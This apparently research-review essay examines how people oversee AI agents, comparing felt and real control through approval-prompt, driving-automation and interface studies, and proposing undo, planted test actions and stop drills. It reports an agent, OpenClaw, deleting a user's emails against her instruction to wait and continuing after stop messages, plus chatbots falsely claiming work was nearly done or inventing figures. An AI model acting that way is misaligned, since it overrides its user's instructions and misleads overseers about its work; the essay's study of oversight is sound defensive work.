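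Other evidence suggests that people can approve of a result without feeling in control, or the reverse. In the planning experiment by He and colleagues, the most confident participants were those with no influence on the work. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks, including emailing a professor. They regretted letting the agent act without showing them a preview, even when they rated the output as successful. They trusted the agent least on the email task, where they also most wanted to approve its actions beforehand (4.65 out of 5).

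In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people faced manipulative website designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, both when they used the sites themselves and when they supervised recordings of an agent. They avoided ten of the 16 designs more often when supervising, four equally often and two less often. Yet the interviews suggested that supervising made them feel less in control. That feeling may have been accurate, since some of the improvement probably came from the agent's own choices.

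Checking may do little to make people feel in control. Among the 153 chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust*, those who said they double-checked answers more often felt hardly any more in control (a correlation of 0.06). People who were comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong felt somewhat more in control (0.30). A single survey can't show causation, but this fits the idea that people feel in control when they change something. If so, a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong may not feel more in control, even if the check was valuable.

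The most direct comparison is in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 37 people supervised an agent through an ordinary chat window and through an interface called TaskVM, which lists what the agent should change, what it must leave alone and what the applications currently show. The agent's recorded steps were the same in both. People rated their overall control at 5.35 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.35 with the chat window. But when they answered questions about what the agent had changed and what it was still meant to do, their average confidence was about 70% with either interface. They got all the answers right in 12 of 21 cases with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with the chat window. The comparison between control and confidence is limited because people rated their control once per interface and reported their confidence on only a few occasions.

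Yang and colleagues also scored how well people corrected the agent's course, and 18 of 35 attempts succeeded with each interface. These equal rates are weak evidence that TaskVM raised felt control without raising real control, because something in the procedure, such as which tasks people did in which session, probably decided who succeeded. Of the 37 participants, 18 succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat window, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, the odds against this pattern would be about a billion to one. TaskVM also gave people a working way to undo the agent's steps, which they used 17 times, compared with four in the chat condition, so they may have been right to feel more in control with it.

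In *Rasoi* (2026), 12 developers tried a visual display of the changes a coding agent had made. Ten said it made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, and some described this as a matter of control. Only two said it made them trust the agent more. Confidence in one's own understanding is probably closer to feeling in control than confidence in a result is, because it concerns what the reviewer could do if something were wrong.

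To separate the two, researchers could ask reviewers both how likely the work is to be right and what catch rate they predict for themselves, the question described earlier for approval prompts. Someone who knowingly skipped the review could reasonably be 95% confident in the work and predict a catch rate of 5%.

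## Watching an agent and stopping it in time

Someone watching an agent work has to catch a mistake before the agent does something that stopping it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, and they rarely know how long they have. A reviewer who needs ten extra minutes to find a mistake in finished work usually loses only that time.

### Five delays and a deadline

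To prevent harm by stopping an agent, an overseer has to notice that something is happening, understand what it means, decide to step in, and act. The system then has to obey. The overseer succeeds only if

notice + understand + decide + act + obey < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose an agent is clearing out a company's storage. A line in its trace lists a folder for removal, and 40 seconds later the agent permanently deletes the folder, which held the only backup of the customer database.

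| Step | Delay | Time since the line appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer looks at the trace and sees the line | 20 s | 20 s |
| They work out what the folder contains | 15 s | 35 s |
| They decide that the agent is wrong | 8 s | 43 s |
| They press stop | 2 s | 45 s |
| The agent halts | 5 s | 50 s |

The agent halts ten seconds too late. Even a button that took no time to press and halted the agent instantly wouldn't help, because the overseer doesn't decide to stop the agent until 43 seconds have passed, which is already too late. If they were reading the trace and saw the line after two seconds, they would stop the agent with eight seconds to spare.

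How soon an overseer notices a problem depends on how often they look. Suppose the first sign appears three minutes before the harm, and the overseer needs one minute to respond after noticing it. To prevent the harm, they have to look within two minutes of the sign appearing. Their chance of doing so is 20% if they check the trace every ten minutes and 50% if they check every four. The stop button works equally well in both cases, but the overseer who checks more often has much more control over the harm.

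Engineers who design automated cars use a similar rule. In *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, a request to take over is feasible only if the driver has time to react, take hold of the controls and steady the car. Stopping an agent can also leave a person with unfinished work to sort out. If the agent was moving files between two servers, some files may now be on each.

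### Why watching gets worse

People who watch for rare problems tend to become less attentive over time, because almost nothing they see requires a response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) notes that long periods of passive monitoring can tire people even when they aren't sleepy.

Complacency is a different problem. Someone who has often seen a machine cope expects it to cope again, so they may see a problem and wait for the machine to deal with it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which some drivers used cruise control that normally kept a safe distance from the car in front, and others used a simpler version that only held a constant speed. When the car in front braked and the distance-keeping system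 failed without warning, its users braked later than the other drivers, probably because they expected their own car to brake.

More frequent checks would help with drifting attention, but they may do little about complacency if the person sees the problem and still expects the machine to handle it.

### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

The best evidence of this comes from test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues reported in 2018. Seventy-six people supervised a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, though a person in the back seat was simulating the automation. The researchers had told them to watch the road and step in when necessary, and explained that the car couldn't handle some situations, such as objects in its lane. Drivers who looked away too much got reminders.

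After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car about three seconds ahead. Drivers had already glimpsed it from about 11 seconds away. Their own car did not brake or warn them.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. Nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%). Pipkorn and colleagues reanalysed the videos and found that all but one of the 76 drivers had kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

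Afterwards, drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. The times in this table are medians, in seconds before the car reached the object:

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked surprised | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Put hands on the wheel, if they were off it | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Started steering | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Number who crashed | 21 | 0 |

The high-trust drivers looked surprised at about the same time as the other group but steered 0.8 seconds later, so most of their delay seems to have come after they noticed the object. A car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time. In interviews or questionnaires after the drive, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

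Attention probably mattered too. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also looked surprised later than those who didn't, although this difference did not meet the strict significance threshold that Pipkorn and colleagues used.

Participants rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag may explain it by saying they trusted the car. Participants also knew they were in a study, with researchers on board, so some may have assumed nobody would let them crash. These are good reasons not to expect 28% of drivers to crash in similar situations on real roads, but they don't explain why keeping hands on the wheel made so little difference.

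The drivers who crashed could have taken over at any time, and may have known it, but they didn't think they had to. Asking them how in control they felt might not have revealed this mistake about the car. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* suggests that feeling little control can be dangerous too, because drivers who no longer feel that they are controlling the car may expect it to alert them when they need to take over, even if it needs constant supervision. If this is right, an accurate feeling of having little control can still make people slower to step in.

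### How long people need, and how long they get

Most studies of takeover times concern cars that alert drivers to take over, so drivers don't have to discover the problem themselves. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 papers on such takeovers, cite an analysis of 520 cases from the literature in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Within studies, a minority of drivers usually take much longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time will give them too little.

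People generally take over better when they have more time, although they also respond more slowly. Very early requests can backfire because drivers may mistake them for false alarms.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two vehicles requested a takeover about half a second before they left their lane. The drivers had a clear request and a working steering wheel, but the request came far too late, so they had hardly any control over whether the car stayed in its lane.

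Drivers who get no request to take over are in a worse position. A simulator study, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, concluded that people are generally unsuited to monitoring partial automation if they have to recognise the danger themselves.

### What drivers believe the car will do

Many drivers misunderstand the systems they supervise. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three driving systems that require constant supervision. CBS News reported that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The word "Assist" may have helped Nissan's drivers understand their system's limits, but IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated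 vehicles as self-driving* acknowledges that the groups also differed in age and sex.

The NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that overreliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024. Both cars hit stationary vehicles, and according to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver in San Antonio had only glanced at the road while searching for a charging station, and the car's monitoring system did not detect the distraction. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about how well people watch automation, because the NTSB found that the driver was impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 mph over the limit.

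Advertising may encourage such mistakes. The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed.

Design can also affect whether drivers are willing to step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey that asked 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation about situations most people would find unnerving. Owners whose cars let them steer without switching the automation off were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would leave the wheel alone. The lead researcher, Alexandra Mueller, thinks drivers may hesitate to steer if they then have to reactivate the system each time. Overseers might similarly put off stopping an agent if doing so would lose an hour of work.

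### From cars to software agents

The results on expectations probably carry over to agents. An overseer who believes that the agent or an automated check will catch the agent's mistakes has a reason to wait when something looks odd. The test-track drivers waited even though they were holding the wheel and the researchers had warned them about the car's limits. A warning in an agent's documentation is therefore unlikely to be enough, and having a stop button within reach may also do little to help.

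The times from driving don't carry over to overseeing agents. An overseer may need several minutes to work out what a command does, while anyone who can drive recognises a stationary car at a glance. But overseers can often take longer to decide than a driver at 70 km/h, because pausing an agent for an hour before it deletes something often does little harm.

People also have more time to respond to many of an agent's mistakes because those mistakes can be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, often without information about what happened to the output afterwards. Even if the figure is right, about eight in every 1,000 actions would be impossible to undo.

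Stopping an agent may also be less direct than taking over from a car's automation. Turning the steering wheel overrides the automation, but telling an agent to stop may only send it a message, which the software has to deliver and the model has to follow.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's study also found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

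Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. The Decoder is less impressed and says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate nearly doubles, but that is only four more interruptions per 100 turns.

Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action. The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the data five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

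An interruption can't replace an approval, because an approval prompt holds the action back until the user answers, while an interruption usually comes after the agent has acted. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that each user instruction leads to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. At ten actions per turn, someone who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 110 actions. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, so if it contains ten actions, a new one starts every four or five seconds. That is enough time to notice that Claude is rewriting the wrong function, but hardly enough to read a deletion command and stop it.

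People seem to interrupt Claude mostly to direct its work, judging by the reasons they give or that Claude infers from the session. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% users had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic doesn't list preventing harm among the common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it.

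More interruptions don't necessarily mean more control. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

Experienced users who drop approval prompts seem better able to steer a project than to stop any single irreversible action. They may not have given up much protection, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic's data show how often people interrupted, but not how often they did so in time. To compare the two strategies, researchers could plant the same harmful actions in sessions with and without approval prompts and record how often users stop them before they cause harm.

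Agents can also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The overseer can then take as long as they need, but this depends on the agent recognising that it should ask.

### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described losing control of OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting emails anyway.

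In a screenshot described by Willison (2026), Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to clear the inbox. Yue could not stop it by phone and ran to the computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue later told the agent that it stopped only after "I killed all the processes on the host."

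Yue noticed the problem while the agent was still working and objected within about a minute of asking about it, but the messages from the phone had no apparent effect on the agent. Shutting down its processes worked, but Yue had to reach the computer first, which added to the delay while the agent kept deleting.

A separate failure had started the deletions. Yue's inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. The instruction to wait for approval was lost. This explains why the agent acted without permission, but not why it ignored later messages telling it to stop. Yue's account doesn't establish whether the software held those messages back until the agent finished its current run, or the model received them and continued.

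Reports also disagree about the damage. TechBriefly (2026) says the agent deleted more than 200 emails, Goldman (2026) says it deleted the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it tried to delete emails. One command in the screenshot refers to putting messages in the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may have had much longer to recover some of them than it seemed at the time.

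Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, which was never large enough to trigger compaction. Those weeks of success also gave Yue little reason to practice stopping the agent with a message from the phone, which might have shown whether that worked.

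## Designs that change felt control, real control or both

Yue could send the agent a message by phone telling it to stop, but the message had no apparent effect. A designer could make a control like that more convincing, for example by displaying "Stopping", without making it stop anything. A designer could also make the control work but leave users as unsure of it as before. To tell these changes apart, researchers have to measure both how much control people feel and what effect their choices have, and many studies measured only one.

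### Settings that do nothing

Social media companies often give people settings whose effects are hard to check, such as "See fewer posts like this". Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as people expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting worked at random. An overseer who reacts this way to a faulty setting might keep adjusting it and never report it.

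Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) tested the idea again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that only shuffled the posts into random groups. The rest had either no slider or a button that swapped the first two threads.

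In the original experiment, the dummy slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new one, the largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points. Only 64 of the 226 people with the dummy slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance that someone felt in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider had no clearly larger effect.

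The original slider may also have been useful because its feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider let people see more posts, even if it chose them at random. In the newer experiment, people could see more just by scrolling.

Hsu and colleagues then combined data from 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds. Those who had a slider but didn't use it reported more control, but not more satisfaction, than those without one. By control, they may have meant that they could change the feed, while those who used the slider may have meant that they had changed it. An overseer with an untested stop button could feel in control because they think they can stop the agent, and be wrong.

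### A flash when you press the key

Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, changed only how an object responded to a keypress. In each experiment, 24 people pressed a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. They knew that the computer would often stop the circle regardless of what they did. It did so in 86% of trials in the first two experiments. In half of these automatic trials, pressing the key made the circle flash white, which was unrelated to the braking.

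People rated from 0 to 10 how far they felt they had stopped the circle themselves:

| What happened in automatic trials | No flash | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Circle flashed at the keypress, experiment 1 | 5.82 | 6.08 |
| Circle flashed at a random moment, experiment 1 | 5.91 | 5.54 |
| Circle flashed at the keypress, experiment 2 | 5.07 | 5.51 |
| A square appeared above the circle at the keypress, experiment 2 | 4.97 | 5.16 |

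The square made no significant difference, so the response apparently has to come from the object itself, at the right moment. When people stopped the circle themselves, their ratings averaged between 6.3 and 6.9. The well-timed flash therefore restored between a quarter and a third of the feeling of control they lost to automation, without giving them any actual control. In a third experiment, people knew they were always in control of the braking, and the flash had no effect.

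Nakashima and Kumada also report that the flash raised ratings most among people whose ratings had fallen most under automation. That correlation (0.43) may be partly an artefact, because they calculated both the fall and the recovery from the same no-flash rating. Anyone who happened to give an unusually low no-flash rating would seem to show both a large fall and a large recovery.

Nakashima and Kumada caution that the method wouldn't help people who only watch a system. But people answer an approval prompt with a keypress or a click, so an animation that makes the agent seem to respond could strengthen their feeling of control in the same way.

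Ordinary interfaces may make people feel more in control than they are, without any deception. Madary (2022), in *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction*, argues that predictable, effortless interfaces provide the cues that make people feel in control, even when they are reacting automatically. Madary compares this to everyday slips, such as when a person who had moved their food to a new fridge kept opening the old one. An overseer who has approved 50 edits to a test folder might approve an edit to the live website just as automatically, and still feel that they had made a decision.

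### Letting people adjust the answer slightly

People often stop using an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would use an algorithm more if they could change its answers. In the first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 school students on a maths test and earned more for smaller errors. They could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

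Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. If they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and if they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73% did. In a second study with 816 people, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered:

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
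| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could change the model's forecasts also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model. Their changes didn't improve accuracy. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts as they were, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or adjust them freely. In the first round, people who could adjust freely did worse than the model alone, while those with limited adjustments did about as well as it. These two groups were equally satisfied with the process, and more satisfied than people who couldn't change anything.

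In the second round, people could choose their method. Those who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. Because people chose their own methods, these groups may have differed in other ways. However, people offered limited adjustment also did better as a group than those offered free adjustment.

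These studies measured satisfaction, confidence and choices, but not felt control. People may have wanted some control, as Dietvorst and colleagues conclude, or may have thought that a small correction would improve the forecasts. A further study found the effect with human forecasts too. Permission to make small changes raised the share of people who used another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who used the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

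Limiting changes is useful when the system is better than the person and the person has nothing to add. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that larger changes may improve forecasts when people have information the algorithm lacks. Overseers of AI agents often have such information. If an agent drafts an email to the wrong customer, letting the overseer edit the email's tone might make the agent more acceptable, but the overseer needs to be able to change the recipient.

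### Why designers might want to raise the feeling

The best argument for these designs is that people won't use a system they don't accept, and may stop paying attention to one they don't feel part of. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* makes both points and suggests weighing the ethical problems of an illusion of control against the benefit of keeping an operator engaged. Ueda and colleagues found that joystick users felt in control even at 90% automation, and suggest that a small contribution from the person may be enough to maintain that feeling.

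But feeling engaged is useful for oversight only if it makes people catch more mistakes, and neither the flash experiments nor the slider experiments tested that. The feeling could also make people less careful. Hsu and colleagues cite a study in which people with more detailed control over who saw their information decided to share more of it. An overseer with an impressive set of controls might give an agent access to more accounts for the same reason.

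Companies sometimes install controls that do nothing, such as buttons at pedestrian crossings and "close door" buttons in lifts. The stakes are higher when a setting misleads people about who can see their data. Hsu and colleagues argue that dummy social media controls are rarely ethical, and give the example of a Facebook setting that seemed to restrict information to friends, although Facebook still shared it with apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. A dummy stop button on an agent would be even harder to defend, because someone might rely on it in an emergency.

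Vendors have a commercial reason to make people feel capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many felt that AI had made them better able to shape their lives, and this feeling often mattered more to them than the AI's mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly reported that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, but the owner kept using it. A medical student whose chatbot had made up an investment figure said their trust couldn't be broken because they had never trusted it.

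This kind of agency is broader than control over the system, since someone can feel that a chatbot has helped their career without feeling that they control what it writes. The study recruited people who still used AI every day, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped after a serious mistake. Most of the researchers worked for Google or a firm called Gemic, and they acknowledge that people may feel more capable without being so. Some participants shared this doubt, including one who used AI for data analysis and had to resist asking a chatbot to work out a simple sum.

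### Announcing the next action and the reasons for it

An announcement can give an overseer real control by letting them notice a problem earlier. In the storage example above, the agent deleted a folder 40 seconds after naming it in the trace, and the overseer needed 50 seconds to stop it. If the agent had announced the deletion two minutes ahead, the overseer would have had 70 seconds to spare. If it had announced the deletion and deleted the folder immediately, the overseer would have understood what was happening but couldn't have prevented it.

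In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues ran two experiments in which people supervised simulated aircraft. Messages about what the system would do next made people more accepting of it and improved performance. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, the messages also made people feel more in control. This is some of the best evidence that one design can both increase the feeling of control and improve performance, although better performance doesn't show that people became better at catching the system's mistakes.

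*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) found that people showed a stronger sense of agency and performed better in an obstacle-avoidance task when a system reported how confident it was. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) then varied how reliable the system was. They analysed data from 34 people who had to work out whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right and steer away from it. In some trials people chose the direction, and in others they had to follow the system's choice.

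When people chose for themselves, they were right 82.2% of the time if they could see the system's confidence and 78.8% if they couldn't. But the difference was significant only with the most reliable system, so a confidence score from an unreliable agent may help very little.

The evidence about felt control is weaker because Vantrepotte and colleagues measured it only through temporal binding. When the system showed its confidence, binding was stronger with the least reliable system (an average error of −184 ms) than with the most reliable one (−121 ms). They suggest that people put in more effort when they could see that the system was unsure. But when the system didn't show its confidence, binding was stronger in trials where people had to obey it (−156 ms) than in trials where they chose freely (−121 ms). People had less control over the direction when they had to obey, so binding should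 have been weaker in those trials if it measures control.

Announcements take time to read and can be wrong. An agent may describe a deletion as "cleaning up temporary files" because it has misunderstood what the files are. Its reasons would then reassure the overseer about the mistake they need to catch, much as the redesigned trace display made people more confident in wrong answers. A safer design would have the software around the agent generate the factual part of the announcement, such as which files the command will delete, and leave only the reasons to the agent.

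### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people's forecasts differed from a model's by 8.2 percentiles on average when they saw the model's forecast first, and by 18.7 when they didn't see it. Asking overseers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer should therefore make that judgement more independent.

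Judging before seeing the AI's answer isn't always better. In that study, people who saw the model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who had to choose between using the model unchanged and ignoring it, and none of them made very large errors. Judging first is more likely to help when the person has information the AI lacks, such as which customer has asked not to receive emails. It also helps only if the person then weighs both answers, since someone who always prefers their own won't correct their mistakes.

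An approval prompt could use this idea by asking, before it shows the agent's request, "Who should receive this file, and what should it contain?" The software could then highlight any difference between the answer and the request. This proposal has not been tested with AI agents. Even if each answer took only 20 seconds, 100 prompts a day would add more than half an hour of work, so the question would make sense only for a few important actions. Overseers who found it tedious might start typing "as requested". The check would also fail if the overseer and the agent had both misread the same instructions.

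### Asking only about actions that can't be undone

People can spend more time on each prompt when there are fewer of them. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, about eight would be irreversible by Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%. At the median decision times in the study by Hossain and colleagues, answering an ordinary prompt for every action would take about four and a half hours, while answering a detailed prompt for each of the eight irreversible actions would take about five minutes.

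Asking less often may not be enough by itself. The researchers who made browser warnings rarer also improved the wording and defaults, and the rule-writers in Yan's experiment still approved most of the overreach that came to them.

Selective approval also depends on sorting actions correctly. A reversible step can prepare for an irreversible one, as when the agent copied invoice rows before emailing them. The approval prompt for the second step should therefore also show the first. The agent shouldn't decide for itself which actions need approval, since it may misjudge them. The rule also shouldn't exist only as an instruction in the conversation, because the software may drop it, as happened to Yue's instruction.

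Overseers may also feel less in control when the agent stops asking about small steps, even if they catch more of the serious mistakes. However, Yan's experiment found no clear sign of this.

### Making more actions reversible

Undo gives overseers more time to catch mistakes. If deleted files go to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, the overseer has 30 days to notice a mistake instead of 40 seconds. They don't have to recognise it before it happens, which people did poorly in the approval experiments.

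The experiment with TaskVM showed that people use undo when it works, but could not show whether undo helps them correct an agent's course.

Letting overseers undo an agent's actions can require storing old versions, which costs money, and holding outgoing emails for ten minutes, which slows the work. Undo also can't make a password secret again once someone has read it. Its failure is harder to notice if nobody checks for mistakes before the 30-day recovery period ends, or if the agent can empty the trash folder itself. Overseers who know they can undo an action may approve it with less thought. That is reasonable if undo reverses everything the action did, but dangerous if it restores a deleted customer record and not the payment that the agent cancelled along with it.

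### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

An automated check can deal with the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to the overseer. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, and an overseer who has to read all 1,000 catches three. A check then allows 960 requests and sends the other 40 to the overseer, including eight of the harmful ones. One in five of the requests the overseer reads is now harmful, instead of one in 100, so they have more reason to read closely. If they catch six of the eight, they stop twice as many harmful requests as before.

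These invented numbers also show how the design could distort felt control. The overseer catches 75% of the harmful requests they see and might reasonably take that as their overall catch rate, but the rate across all ten harmful requests is 60%. Even a perfect overseer could catch no more than eight, because the check never forwards the requests it misclassifies with high confidence.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence for using an automated check than for this division of labour. The check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, but the testers saw each dangerous command unflagged among ordinary ones. They might have done better with a short list of flagged requests. A company could also send the overseer a random sample of the requests the check allowed, to find mistakes it made with high confidence.

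### Telling overseers how many harmful actions they caught

None of these designs necessarily gives overseers an accurate sense of their control, but feedback on planted test actions might. Airports already use this kind of feedback in threat image projection systems, which typically show screeners straight away whether a bag contained a fake threat. This shows that employers can run such tests during ordinary work, but not that the feedback makes screeners' beliefs about their own ability accurate.

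The closest evidence from AI agents is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, feedback helped people find defects but hardly changed their confidence. But the study covered only three solutions, too few to estimate how often people catch defects.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had only watched it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that the people who only watched had made no forecasts of their own, so they never learned how wrong those would have been. This lack of feedback may help explain the difference. Overseers who rarely have to commit to a judgement may also keep a high opinion of their own judgement because they don't find out when it would have been wrong.

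Feedback can also mislead. In earlier work by the same researchers, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred human forecasts, even after seeing that the algorithm was more accurate. An overseer who hears only about the harmful actions they missed may start blocking everything. Feedback should also include how many harmless actions they blocked, and cover enough tests that one lucky or unlucky week doesn't dominate.

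### Asking for a forecast first

If overseers see their results only after writing down how many harmful actions they expect to catch, they can't later decide they had expected the result all along. A written forecast is more reliable than memory, since the order of successes in the coin-toss experiment was enough to distort what people remembered.

The forecast takes less than a minute, but asking for it may change what it measures. Hsu and colleagues didn't ask people what they expected from the slider, because marketing research has found that stating an expectation can strengthen the expectation's effects. Overseers may also learn to give a safe answer such as 50%, especially if their manager can see it. Keeping individual forecasts private would make honest ones more likely.

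### Rehearsing the stop

A drill tests whether overseers can notice a problem and halt the agent before it does damage. It can also correct false beliefs about what a button does. An easy first step is to ask overseers what they think will happen when they press "stop". Hsu and colleagues recommend that people who audit social media settings ask users a similar question, because a mismatch between what users believe and what a setting does is a clear warning.

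Drills interrupt work and need a safe copy of the files. If overseers know exactly when a drill will happen, it tests how quickly they can press a button but not whether they would notice the problem. Success in a drill can also create misplaced confidence. Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small inbox but failed on a large one, so a successful drill on a small inbox might have been falsely reassuring too.

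### A worked example

Suppose a company has ten overseers who each answer 50 approval prompts a day, half about messages to customers and half about changes to files. The results below are invented. The forecast, running feedback and stop drill are proposals that have not been tested with AI agents. Researchers have tried planted test actions and more detailed prompts with agents, but only in short experiments.

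1. **Forecast.** Each overseer privately predicts how many of 100 harmful requests they would stop, and how many of 100 harmless ones they would block. The averages are 70 and 5.
2. **Test.** Over 40 working days, the company mixes 200 planted harmful requests into the team's 20,000 prompts, so that they make up 1% of the total. Half are messages and half are file changes. The software never carries them out.
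3. **Compare.** The team stops 80 of the 200, or 40%, which is 30 points below the forecast. It also blocks 5% of the real requests, as predicted, and someone reviews a sample of those to check that they were harmless.
4. **Explain.** The software tells overseers about each planted request after they answer. At the end they see the results by type, which are 60 of 100 for file changes and only 20 of 100 for messages.
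5. **Change the design.** Message prompts now show the full text, the recipient and the original instruction. The company also holds each approved message for ten minutes.
6. **Repeat.** The overseers make new forecasts, and the company runs the test again with new planted requests.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast catch rate | 70% | 50% |
| Harmful messages stopped | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
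| Harmful file changes stopped | 60 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Overall catch rate | 40% | 56% |
| Forecast minus result | +30 points | −6 points |
| Real requests blocked | 5% | 6% |

The overseers now catch more than before, though they expect to catch less. The remaining gap of six points between their expected and actual catch rates is within the sampling error of about seven points. The catch rate rose mainly for messages, where the prompts had changed, and hardly at all for file changes, where the overseers received only feedback. That suggests the new prompts caused the increase, although messages also had more room for improvement. The company could test this further by giving the new prompts to only half of the overseers at first.

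A team result is reliable enough to act on, but the company shouldn't use one test to rank individual overseers. Each overseer saw only 20 planted requests per test, so someone who caught eight might have a true catch rate from about 20% to 60%.

If the detailed message prompts take 39 seconds instead of 16, each overseer spends about ten more minutes a day on them. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, about 20 harmful requests arrive in 40 days, and the overseers would still approve about nine of them at the new catch rate. The ten-minute hold gives them another chance to stop some of the messages, but only if something prompts them to look again.

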